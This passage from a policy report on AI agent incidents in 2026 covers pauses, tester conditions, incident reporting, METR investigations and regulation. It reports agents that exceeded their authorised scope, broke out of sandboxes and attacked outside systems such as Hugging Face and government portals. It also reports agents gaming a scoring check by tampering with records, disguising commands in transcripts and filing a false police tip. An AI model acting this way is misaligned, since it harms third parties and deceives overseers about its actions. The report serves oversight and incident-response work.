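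These results show that the test was demanding. They also make it likely that some flaws remain, since a search that finds many flaws rarely finds all of them. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so a difficult route, or one that the monitors would detect, could still exist.

Independent evidence was incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

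Safety cases could make such decisions easier to check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters when access returns in stages, because a model that is safe to train offline may not be safe with access to staff email. Three days before its restart, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to Raj, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

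### Withheld and limited releases

A developer can also keep a model from the public while its own staff or selected customers use it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This fault matters in office work as well as in hacking exercises, since a complaints agent that had it might search another department's records when an order number fails to load. Before release, developers could usefully test a model by giving it tasks whose easiest solution requires slightly exceeding its permissions, and counting how often it does so.

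OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back. The paper describes three stages: research in sandboxes, practical work by OpenAI's employees, and release to outside users. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software.

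A model withheld from the public still poses a risk inside the company. An employee's agent may have access to source code and internal credentials that no customer's agent could reach. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model, more capable than Mythos 5, that its staff used heavily in August. In the risk report that covers this model, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the chance that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing the hacking incidents.

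Releasing a model only to selected users partly suspends it. The developer can choose organisations with competent security staff, watch their use closely and withdraw access from one of them without affecting the rest. Fewer people can then cause an accident, but the agent they use may be more dangerous because it may have fewer safeguards than the public version. Mythos 5, for example, runs without Anthropic's usual safeguards against use for hacking because its users need hacking skills for defensive work.

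In April 2026, OpenAI argued against both releasing models with advanced hacking skills without restriction and limiting them to a small number of organisations. Criminals can already do damage with less capable models, it said, and many organisations run old or badly maintained software. A hospital without access would have to defend itself without the best tools. That is a reason to widen access, but not to give every selected user an agent with the same permissions. A hospital that wants to find flaws in its own software could use the model in a sandbox with no outside connections.

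### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

After the July incidents, Anthropic halted hacking evaluations of its unreleased models by outside parties. It also briefly stopped its own hacking evaluations while it installed a live classifier and moved high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation. It searched recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach forbidden systems. It did find configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

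Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. These practices correspond closely to what went wrong in 2026.

| Condition | What the tester does | Related failure |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Allows one outside connection, to the model, and checks this before every evaluation | An internet connection left open by mistake |
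| Escape test | Has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to get out, under close supervision | OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw |
| Solvable task | Confirms that the exercise has a solution | A faulty AISI prompt made a task look impossible within the rules |
| Explicit scope | States the targets, permitted actions and network limits as instructions | Anthropic's prompts did not say which systems were in scope |
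| Live monitoring | Gives the monitor the scope, and has it alert a person and end any run that goes outside | Agents carried on for hours |

The escape test should run without internet access, ideally inside another sandbox, and the model should stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic also recommends testing at length, because a partner may later run an evaluation thousands of times, so even a rare escape could occur.

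Checking that a task has a solution probably takes the least effort of these measures. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish and may end up in someone else's system. The check has to come shortly before the run, because a target that worked last week may no longer work. But developers also need impossible tasks to test whether a model will admit that it cannot finish, as Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 showed. Those tests need especially strict isolation.

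When an evaluation needs the internet, as AISI's did in July, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This protects less well than isolation, because the monitor has to detect the bad action in time.

Anthropic has resumed outside evaluations under these conditions and follows them itself. It restarted training more selectively. By the end of August most of the work had resumed, but some high-risk practice tasks were still waiting for human review and others for a better classifier. The conditions did not yet cover everyone using a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic was still preparing similar practices for its partners with access to Mythos 5, the model that caused some of the worst incidents.

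### What company policies promised

The idea that developers should decide in advance when to pause predates these incidents. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set risk thresholds, commit to safeguards for each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not ready. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared included conditions for halting development and deployment.

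Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field must have adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

These thresholds, OpenAI's best-known triggers for a pause, explain part of the August pause, because OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be Critical in hacking. They fit the other pauses less well because they measure what a model can do, and those pauses were responses to what the long-running agent and the September model did. The categories that come closest to describing the agents' conduct are long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed both as research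 categories, which did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also includes a process for handling critical safety incidents, from detection to outside reporting.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, and acknowledges that the goals may change. In May, it moved the deadline for part of its security research from mid-May to the end of September so it could work on other security improvements first.

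Anthropic still suspended evaluations and training in the summer. The Greek technology site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that it also delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic described as unrelated to any security incident. Losing the pledge evidently did not prevent pauses, but these lasted weeks and left most of the business running. The old pledge could have required an open-ended halt while competitors moved ahead, and the events of 2026 don't show what Anthropic would do in that situation.

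### Discretion and fixed triggers

Companies have some good reasons to decide for themselves when to pause. A list of triggers will always omit something. For example, nobody wrote a rule about a model that would split a token in two. Discretion also lets a developer match the suspension to the fault. A rule that halted all work after any escape could have stopped the safety research needed to fix the problem.

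A long pause could also leave defenders weaker, because powerful, aligned models may be necessary to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents, according to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (quoted in Willison, 2026). Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. His argument is a better reason to continue some defensive work during a pause than to continue everything.

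OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not tell whether other developers applied comparable standards. A company that expects its rivals to carry on may conclude that it would lose customers by pausing without making the world much safer. Shared rules would reduce that problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for developers and governments to act together on the pace of development.

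The same competition is the main argument for setting triggers in advance. The executives who decide whether to pause also answer for revenue and release dates, and they have to make that decision when the pressure is greatest. Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release" (tbreak). If the triggers are published, outsiders can check whether a company followed them, which is easier than telling whether a private judgement was sound.

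A company can also rewrite its own rule. Anthropic removed its pledge before the summer's incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework just as it found that Astra might have reached the critical threshold. The new version may well be stricter, and OpenAI says it will cover more of the training process. But a trigger offers little assurance if the company can change it just before it applies.

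The trigger for a pause is also hard to measure. In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. For now, a pause tied to such a score would be easy to dispute.

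Incidents make better triggers because they are easier to recognise. Whether an agent has entered an outsider's system without permission is a yes-or-no question, although the company may need time to answer it. A developer could commit to suspending the affected model and environment whenever this happens, and let its staff decide how much further to go. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works somewhat like this.

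Fixed conditions for ending a suspension have a precedent at Anthropic. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, paused most new product features, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its earlier work. Most teams had met them by early summer. But the effort overlooked outside evaluations, where the July incidents were discovered. Fixed criteria can prevent a company from declaring too early that it has solved the problems on its list, but someone still has to check which uses of the model the list omits before restoring access.

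## Reporting and investigating incidents

If the complaints agent sends one customer's address to another customer, the firm can suspend the agent within minutes, but the customer whose address leaked can protect herself only if the firm tells her. The companies and public bodies whose systems AI agents entered in 2026 also needed to be told before they could protect themselves, and some learned of it months later.

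### What each step allows others to fix

A developer or deployer must detect an incident before it can stop the agent and close the route the agent used. It can then notify the affected party, which can change stolen passwords, restore deleted records and look for further damage. Anthropic says that two of the three organisations its models had broken into had not noticed anything when it contacted them in July, and that it was still trying to reach the third.

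A government that receives a report can check whether other agencies have the same weakness and decide whether to warn them. Anthropic's October disclosures covered websites run by federal, state and local agencies. An official who saw one odd form would probably have dismissed it, but a central office with all the reports could have connected them.

Publishing incidents helps other developers find their own. Anthropic began reviewing its hacking evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It found three incidents the next day. Outside review tests the developer's explanation, and preparing for a review can uncover more incidents. Anthropic found its fourth in August, while it was gathering transcripts for METR.

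Reporting quickly makes mistakes more likely. Anthropic says its July account of what Claude believed was overconfident partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. The affected organisations did not need an explanation of Claude's beliefs, so a first notice can give the times, systems and data involved and leave out the cause until the company has investigated it.

### How long each step took

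The table gives the dates for six cases, with the delay since the previous known step in brackets. A dash means the accounts discussed here give no date.

| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August (about 7 months) | By 9 September | – | 9 September |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July (about 3 months for the earliest) | From 27 July (3 days) | – | 30 July (3 days) |
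| Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI | 18 June | – | 10 September (84 days) | Same notice | About 25 September (about 15 days) |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI | From 11 July | – | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself | – | 16 July by Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July by OpenAI (5 days) |
| US visa forms, Anthropic | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 (about 13 months for the earliest) | 8 October (about 2 weeks) | Same notice | 9 October (1 day) |
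| Philadelphia tip, Anthropic | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 days) | White House, by 9 October | 9 October (2 days) |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the incident. Detecting the false Philadelphia tip took 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about it. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it started with hacking evaluations in July, then looked for equally severe incidents elsewhere, and only afterwards searched for milder ones. Looking for the worst cases first makes sense, but it helps explain why the false tip took so long to find. The year of the August visa applications also comes from PJ Media. Other accounts give only the month, so the 13-month delay is less certain than the rest.

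The 84 days in the Medicare case can't be divided in the same way, because they don't show when OpenAI first knew of the breach. The disclosure was also incomplete. Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police* reports that OpenAI revealed a breach of a second Australian government agency about a week after the first breach became public.

The Hugging Face attack became public soonest, largely because the victim noticed it. According to the blog post *Seven hundred AIs hacked Hugging Face for nothing* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to act. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, an internal team observed the models' unauthorised communication in late May,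 but nobody escalated the matter. Because the team had already seen the communication, it needed a rule about whom to tell rather than better monitoring.

### Objections to the delays

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to The Pulse of NH. They also said Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards so that its models do not affect city systems without the city's knowledge. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police made the incident public before Anthropic did, and that they described this as a matter of government transparency.

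Anthropic said in its report that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It had stopped the testing process when it discovered the tip and, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, notified every agency involved. Anthropic did not name the outside organisations in its report, partly because some had asked it not to.

The impact was small only because the police website had treated the tip as spam. On 28 September Anthropic had no obvious way of knowing that without asking the police. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent another nine days on it after the company knew it was false. A phone call on the first day would have taken Anthropic very little effort, even if the company needed longer to prepare a full report.

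Casar objected to how little Anthropic disclosed as well as how late. He wrote to the company on 10 August and received a reply on 24 August that he called insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs and, in his view, had not fully answered most of his questions. He particularly wanted to know how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, and whether Anthropic had told anyone. He also observed that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

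Anthropic had said in July that it could not release more than one transcript at that stage without risking harm to the affected organisations. A week after Casar's second letter, it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which answered some of his questions. It released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and the results of its experiments. It also explained that Mythos 5 had tried to get money because it needed a phone number to register an email address. The model tried to use credentials for online payment services and to find cryptocurrency, without success.

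The assessment also reported the much larger search of stored transcripts that followed the discovery of the fourth incident. The search partly answers Casar's question about how often models had gone outside their limits. But Anthropic was looking for incidents as severe as the ones it knew about, so it did not count every time a model left its container.

Casar's remark about Anthropic's systems is harder to answer. The company found the first three incidents because a competitor had disclosed one, and the fourth because an outside reviewer needed records.

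### Reporting rules in California, New York and the EU

Three laws require AI developers to report some incidents to a public authority. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's definition. The EU's AI Act requires reports from developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

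| | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from stolen model files or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
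| New York | Broadly the same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

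California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. An incident counts as harm from such a risk only if the risk has materialised.

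The Hugging Face attack did not kill or injure anyone, and no account puts the damage near $1 billion, so the remaining California category is deception. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The attack could meet much of that definition. METR found that the agents had worked on ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that some had succeeded in disguising the commands they ran. OpenAI meant the evaluation to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception. It is less clear whether the conduct showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The fact that hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together suggests that it did. OpenAI could answer that the agents were only trying to get a better score on a test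 and hid very little. A cautious developer would report the attack, but one that wanted to avoid reporting could make this argument.

Under the EU rules, the attack is unlikely to count as serious harm to property. It could count as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights if the agents took Europeans' personal data unlawfully. Under the voluntary code, companies should also report serious security breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. However, the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, which may exempt the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

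The Philadelphia tip does not come close to meeting any of these definitions. Claude Haiku 4.5 caused no serious harm to anyone, disrupted no infrastructure and did not try to deceive Anthropic. None of the three sets of rules would have required Anthropic to tell anyone about the tip, whenever it happened. New York's Act was not yet in force in either case, but its definition would probably give the same results as California's.

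These rules were written for disasters, and most of the incidents of 2026 were smaller. Even when an incident qualifies, the company must report it to a public authority, not to the party whose system the agent entered, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require the company to notify that party. California also exempts the reports from public records requests and publishes only anonymous summaries. A company could therefore comply fully and the public could still learn almost nothing about the incident.

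Another weakness is that California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have shortened the seven months that Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed. A developer that searches its records less will also find fewer incidents to report. Shorter deadlines would help with delays like the nine days in Philadelphia, but the longer delays call for a duty to look for incidents, such as a requirement to monitor every run in which an agent could reach the internet. Reporting would also be simpler if a developer had to notify the system's owner whenever its agent entered a system without permission, because nobody would first need to argue about catastrophic risk.

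### The "not optional" statement

On 9 October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures that day by telling AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

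This statement came from the force and was not a rule or order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, although news reports have sometimes attributed it to the FTC. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the force, and The Indian Express reports that its director of public affairs repeated the message on X.

The statement cites no law. It calls disclosure "a critical national security obligation" and refers to the government's responsibility to protect its systems and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. The memorandum is presumably the accord that six of them signed at the White House in September. When asked whether that accord was binding, President Trump described it as "morally" binding, and one side cannot make a voluntary agreement compulsory by later declaring it so. Curi and colleagues also point out that the statement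 did not explain how the government would enforce the requirement or what penalties a company would face.

*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) describes the FTC's broad authority to investigate unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers. If a company promised customers that it would report incidents promptly and then concealed one, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions, as it did in its 2024 inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. Neither power creates a general duty to report incidents, and a late call to the Philadelphia police seems unlikely to count as deceiving consumers.

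The FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but by 1 October it had not said whether it had found any violation. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency before Ferguson, advised taking the investigation "with a huge grain of salt", because its chair has said that the president decides what the agency does. She wants Congress to legislate instead. Khan is a political opponent of the administration, but she is right that there is a gap in the law. Unless the government cites a statute, "not optional" describes how officials intend to treat a company that stays silent, and they may have many informal ways to put pressure on it.

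The force had asked for immediate transparency towards the affected organisations and the public. Anthropic partly met this demand late that same Friday, when it published its report without naming the organisations. If an affected agency asks to remain anonymous, the company cannot both honour that request and make a full public disclosure.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of a 2026 incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to it. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, starting on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files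 from the agents' unauthorised message board.

The investigation found that the trouble often began with a broken task. Some agents had mistakenly been given software that couldn't be broken into through the specified flaw, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret text that proved success. They didn't submit it straight away because they believed the scoring system would check their transcripts to see whether they had found it properly. They then began changing the target software, tampering with the records or interfering with the scoring. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face.

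The investigators understand that OpenAI had never added the check. The agents could have cheated successfully at the start, and they spent much of the incident trying to get round a check that did not exist.

They also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained disguised commands, all on a small scale. This matters for every other investigation because transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did. A reviewer should compare transcripts with network records and other logs that the agent could not write to.

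A two-day review would have misdescribed how the agents were organised. The first visit was meant to be the only one, but OpenAI invited the investigators back after they raised questions, and a third time after they said their data was incomplete. They learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' project, was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

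OpenAI set the investigators' scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest.

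Some of the investigation's limits had nothing to do with OpenAI. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data also missed a small part of the agents' activity. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. The investigators acknowledge they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but this influence is a strong reason not to make outside review depend on a company's invitation.

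### METR's reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives investigators more time, initially eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. It will examine all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic had studied only briefly.

If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR had not published its findings by then, though it published two other reviews of Anthropic that autumn.

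Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected later reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic had since promised outside evaluators much wider access.

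Reviewers with wider access may still be unable to publish the evidence they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reviewers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened and whether they mattered to its findings, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

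An incident report should need fewer such redactions, since the times, targets and actions of an attack reveal little about how to build a better model. The agents' reasoning is more sensitive, as OpenAI's limit on quotations shows. A reasonable test of the Anthropic investigation will be whether METR can publish enough of that reasoning for others to judge its account of what the models believed. Anthropic has already changed its mind on that question.

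A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggests requiring this by law after incidents above a set severity if companies won't grant it. Voluntary access got investigators into OpenAI quickly, and the company gave them more data whenever they asked. A legal right to access would matter most for the subjects OpenAI excluded, including how the company's models broke into its infrastructure and whether its planned fixes were likely to work.

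## Official guidance, legal duties and liability

Most official advice on agents is voluntary, as was the access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR's investigators. A deployer can ignore the advice without breaking the law, although a court may later ask why it took the risk. Most binding duties apply only to particular uses of AI, such as hiring, or to particular industries, such as finance, and few mention agents.

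### Advice from the cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the fullest official advice for deployers, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May, about ten weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. One of their examples of excessive permission is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They recommend giving each agent its own identity, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and preventing the agent from changing its own privileges. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews those permissions only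 once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took each action.

The agencies recommend starting an agent on clearly defined, low-risk tasks, then increasing its autonomy in stages or reducing it after failures. An agent that is unsure should stop and refer the matter to a person. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies give the examples of resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. An agent's request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

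The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes, and requiring a person to agree as well when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents offers little protection if they share a model, because they may make the same mistake. Anthropic's offline monitor, itself a language model, accepted Mythos 5's false belief that the internet was simulated.

Logs should cover the agent's tool calls, memory, reasoning and decisions, and the agent should not be able to write to them. The agencies concede that such logs are very large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find what matters.

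The document gives no error rates and does not estimate how many approvals one person can handle. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the complaints agent, which reads customers' names, addresses and grievances. A firm that deploys one anyway can still follow the rest of the advice. The agencies would put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

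### Guidance from NIST and Singapore

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has focused on establishing which agent acted, for whom and with what authority. In February, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

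The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The responses informed the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published in October. Under these principles, each agent has an identity separate from the people it works for; minimal, temporary and revocable access; and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

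NIST is more sceptical of approval prompts than the cyber agencies are. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST warned in August that people who receive frequent requests may approve them by reflex. As an alternative, NIST pointed to approving a "flight plan" in advance and stopping an agent that departs from it. The warning fits the experiments on approval fatigue, but the flight plan has a weakness for email. A plan could let the complaints agent reply to customers with open orders, and a threat in one of those replies would not depart from the plan.

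Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users take responsibility. Its advice on access and staged deployment resembles the cyber agencies' advice, but it also recommends checking whether human oversight is working, which matters because approvers in the experiments often felt in control when they were not. The framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

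*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a separate US document from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparation to public reporting. (Under an executive order, US agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The document is mainly for developers and testers, but the practices may also apply to deployers. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised payments among the examples of such incidents.

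"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused. If a complaints agent threatens a customer on its own initiative, that could be a control incident, but the agencies would treat the same threat as an attack on the agent if a stranger had prompted it by hiding instructions in an email.

The cyber agencies had published their guidance five months before the document appeared, although National Law Review calls the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims exposed. He is an executive at a security vendor, so he has a commercial interest in organisations' defences. One of the document's ten practices covers coordination with affected parties, but organisations still need their own plans for detecting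 intrusions, even if a developer has a plan for contacting victims.

NIST's frameworks are voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that they often influence what regulators expect and what buyers require. A bank could, for example, make NIST's principles binding on its software supplier by writing them into the contract.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The developer must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

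These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force in July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Under the Act, whether an email agent is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how many mailboxes it can open. The listed uses include hiring, managing workers, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. An agent that answers complaints about late parcels falls outside the list, but the same agent would probably be high-risk if the firm used it to rank job applications arriving by email. Alex would be high-risk if Summit Bridge used it to monitor and evaluate employees through their messages, but probably not if it only summarised the mail. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory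 tasks within the listed uses, unless the system profiles people.

This classification suits AI that makes decisions about people. It fits agents less well, because they can also do harm unrelated to their assigned purpose. Alex could read every email in the company and send messages without approval, yet the oversight duties might not apply to it. Even when the duties apply, they require people who can intervene, but do not generally require a person to approve each action.

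The Act also requires developers of AI systems that deal directly with people, including in ordinary customer service, to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A customer who received a threatening reply would then know that AI wrote it, but the rule would not prevent such a reply.

### Audits, named managers and the White House accord

California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require cybersecurity audits of businesses whose handling of personal information poses a significant security risk. Those with annual revenue above $100 million must complete their first audit by April 2028. The auditor can be an employee but must be independent of the work under review. The audits cover matters such as access controls and logging, so they could reveal that an AI customer-service agent can read the directors' email, but not whether it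 is likely to misuse that access.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is weaker on this point. It requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require an independent audit.

Financial rules do more to settle who is responsible. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks, insurers and other financial firms record what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators can penalise a manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In the US, the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, requires firms to have qualified supervisors review correspondence about their securities business. Supervisors can choose which messages to review according to risk, and they often review them after they have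 been sent.

The advantage of these rules is that nobody has to decide what the agent intended. If a brokerage's agent threatens a client, the regulator can ask who was supervising its correspondence and what that person did. A named manager has a strong reason to insist on narrow permissions, but the rules work only if the manager has the authority and staff to enforce those permissions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures would be useful in an audit law, but the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It covers only these six companies, so a retailer that uses one of their models takes on no duties under it. The value of the audits will depend on who chooses the auditors and, as with METR's reviews, on what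 the auditors can access and are free to publish.

### A threatening email that nobody ordered

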